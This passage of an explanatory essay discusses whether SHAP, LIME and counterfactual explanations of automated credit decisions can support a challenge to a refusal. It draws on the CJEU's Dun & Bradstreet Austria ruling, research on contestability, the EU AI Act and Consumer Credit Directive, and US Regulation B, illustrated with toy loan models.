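Several explanations can reveal more than a single explanation can. For an applicant with a steady income and a short credit history, the all-zero baseline gives income an attribution of 0.20 at the first lender and 0.50 at the second. But the lenders' scores for her are 0.30 and 0.60, so the predictions alone would distinguish the lenders. Günther and colleagues argue that if each explanation is uninformative for a class of models, collecting more of them doesn't help. The number of explanations should matter for simpler classes, but they leave open how many a user would need to detect, for example, discrimination.

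People who use explanations successfully usually know more than the theorems assume. The workers who examined the newsgroup classifier saw several explanations and knew that "Posting" had nothing to do with religion. They also didn't have to work out how the classifier would respond to every possible message.

A developer can supply some of the missing knowledge, such as the maximum depth of a tree or a limit on how fast the slope changes. Günther and colleagues' definition doesn't measure how much this helps. If the slope can't change at all, the model is linear, and its gradient and one prediction determine it. As the limit loosens, the explanation reveals less, but it still counts as informative under the definition for any finite limit, even one too loose to be useful in practice.

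Wrong background knowledge about a model can make its explanation misleading. If the loan applicant knows that a lender adds separate amounts for income and credit history, she can work out the whole formula, 0.10 + 0.50A + 0.30B, from her SHAP shares with the all-zero baseline. If she wrongly assumes that the first lender scores applicants this way, she will expect a score of 0.40 and an approval after losing her steady income, but her score would be 0.10.

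## The law and a refused phone contract in Austria

People refused a contract usually know even less about the company's model than the applicants in these examples, but in the European Union they may have a legal right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that explanation must contain.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold anything further.

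In October 2019, an Austrian court found that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. The company disclosed nothing more, yet the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then took the city to court.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get at least her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The court also had reason to doubt what the company had told her, because according to that information her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had judged her unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

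### What the Court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a significant decision without human involvement. The Court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. People must be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The explanation is meant to let them give their point of view and contest the decision.

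The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, however complex the model is. Handing over a complicated formula, as part of the expert's list might suggest, isn't enough on its own, and neither is describing every step of the calculation. The Court said that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, though this may not be enough in every case.

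A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow this. The Court only interprets EU law, so it left CK's dispute to the Vienna court.

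### Would SHAP or LIME scores be enough?

The judgment does not mention attribution methods. Suppose the operator had used the loan model 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.60AB with a cut-off of 0.50, and had refused a customer with a steady income (A = 1) but a short credit history (B = 0). With the population as the baseline, SHAP would give her income +0.175 and her credit history −0.225. She would learn that her income raised her score and her credit history lowered it, which is more than CK learned from "equal weighting".

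The list omits her score of 0.30, the cut-off and the baseline. Without them, she can't tell whether a longer credit history would have got her the contract. LIME would give different scores for the same two facts, so she would also need to know which method the operator used.

A list of SHAP values also doesn't reliably show which data the operator used, because SHAP can give 0 to a relevant feature and conditional SHAP can give a nonzero value to one the model doesn't use. The operator would have to list the data separately.

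It is less clear whether the scores describe the procedure "actually applied". *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging a different system's approximation of the model. This is fair for LIME but too strong for exact SHAP values, which are calculated from the model's own outputs.

A bare list of scores would therefore probably not meet the Court's standard. A short text that named the data, the main reasons, the cut-off and the changes that would have led to acceptance would have a better chance, but the customer still could not check whether it was true. Researchers have shown that LIME and SHAP can be made to give harmless-looking explanations of a discriminatory model. An authority or court with access to the model could test it directly.

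### What a wrong-looking score proves

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, and LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raised her chance of approval. This seems backwards, so she might cite it as proof that the lender should reverse its decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine what such a result would prove and distinguish four kinds of error, from the strongest ground for a challenge to the weakest.

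| Term | Meaning for a refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | She would in fact have repaid the loan |
| Epistemically contestable | People with her features repay often enough to meet the lender's own cut-off |
| Somewhere contestable | The lender's decision would be wrong, in the second sense, for her or for someone with similar features |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's probability is wrong for her or for someone with similar features |

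Only the first two are reasons to overturn the refusal of her phone contract. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a LIME coefficient with the wrong sign establishes only the last.

Their counterexample has one feature, x, which ranges from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.50. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.50 and 2 − 2x otherwise. For an applicant with x = 0.60, LIME fits a line to the model's estimates for values of x within 0.10. The line has a slope of −2 and matches the model perfectly. The slope should be positive, so the model must be wrong somewhere nearby. At 0.55, for example, it gives 0.90 instead of 0.55. But the lender still correctly approves everyone between 0.50 and 0.70.

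That applicant has nothing to contest, but a model with the wrong slope can also correctly refuse someone. Suppose another model gives 0.60 − x for x near 0.30. An applicant with x = 0.30 gets an estimate of 0.30, which is exactly right, and the lender correctly refuses her. The model's slope is −1 when it should be +1.

Even the weak conclusion, that the model errs somewhere near the applicant, follows only if she is right about which way the feature should count, LIME's copies all lie within a fixed distance of her, their features vary independently, and the surrogate fits well enough. By default, LIME draws copies from a much wider area, so a wrong sign in an ordinary LIME explanation may not prove even this.

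### Counterfactuals as a remedy

A counterfactual can prove slightly more. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deliberately overfitted decision tree on the German Credit data and found that it refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. If two such similar requests deserve the same decision, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual does not show whether the mistake is the refusal or the approval.

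Freiesleben and colleagues consider this too weak to overturn a refusal. That seems right, but it is still a good reason for a person to review the case, which the GDPR also allows applicants to request.

Counterfactuals are better suited to helping people get a different decision next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this recourse and distinguish it from contesting a decision already made. A job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview can look for an internship, but she does not learn whether the employer was right to reject her without it.

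| What the customer may want to know | List of SHAP or LIME scores | One counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Which data the company used | Not reliably | Only the data that the counterfactual changes |
| What counted for or against her | Yes, relative to a baseline or neighbourhood | Only in part |
| What would have changed the result | No | Yes, but only one of the possible ways |
| Whether the decision was correct | No | No |

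Huang and Grote also find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in the data. The second lender from the previous section scores applicants with 0.10 + 0.50A + 0.30B and approves scores above 0.35. If its records wrongly list an applicant's credit history as short and she has no steady income, it refuses her with a score of 0.10. The lender's software might correctly show her that a steady income would have led to approval, but this wouldn't alert her to the error in her credit history.

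If she could see her data and try other values, she would find that the correct entry raises her score to 0.40. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, which would give applicants something like LIT's datapoint editor. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend such access, though they acknowledge it could expose a company's proprietary information.

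They describe two other kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is a relevant fact that the model didn't use, such as a student's earlier drafts when software flags an essay for cheating. The other is disagreement among equally good models. If a lender trains 100 such models and 40 approve an applicant while 60 refuse her, at least 40 of them are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct.

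Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all this evidence. The Court has not gone that far. It required an explanation of the procedure the company applied, and did not mention what other models would have decided. The right to see and check one's own data is better established, and the Court confirmed that a separate part of the same GDPR article guarantees it.

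### Newer European rules

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if they significantly affect a person in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that the right applies even when a human makes the final decision, unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions.

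Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and that date seems not to have changed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Under the amended *Article 113*, the delay applies to the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027.

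Older systems may remain outside the Act for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems in use before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and that special rules apply to public authorities.

Member states must apply the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer, she can ask for a person to step in. She can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, give her own view, and request a review of the decision. The review matters because, as the contestability theorem shows, an explanation alone rarely proves that a refusal was wrong. The directive covers credit agreements, not an ordinary phone service paid for monthly,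 so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

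A ranked list of features comes closer to meeting this duty than it does to meeting the European one. A lender can calculate SHAP values, pick the features that lowered the applicant's score most, and translate each into a standard phrase such as "length of credit history". The lender should not use conditional SHAP, because the notice could then cite a factor the model never scored.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, had warned lenders about such methods. In a 2022 circular, it stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. It also noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't choose the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The agency withdrew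 both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons.

The choice of baseline can change which reasons an applicant receives. Under the commentary to Regulation B, lenders using traditional scoring systems may compare an applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the minimum. Suppose a lender uses the original loan model with a cut-off of 0.25 and refuses an applicant with neither a steady income nor a long credit history. The table shows her SHAP values for each comparison.

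| The applicant compared with | Lack of steady income | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.175 | −0.075 |
| Applicants who only just passed, with a score of 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |

The notice could give both reasons with the first baseline, but with the second it would give only her income, the one thing she would need to change to be approved.
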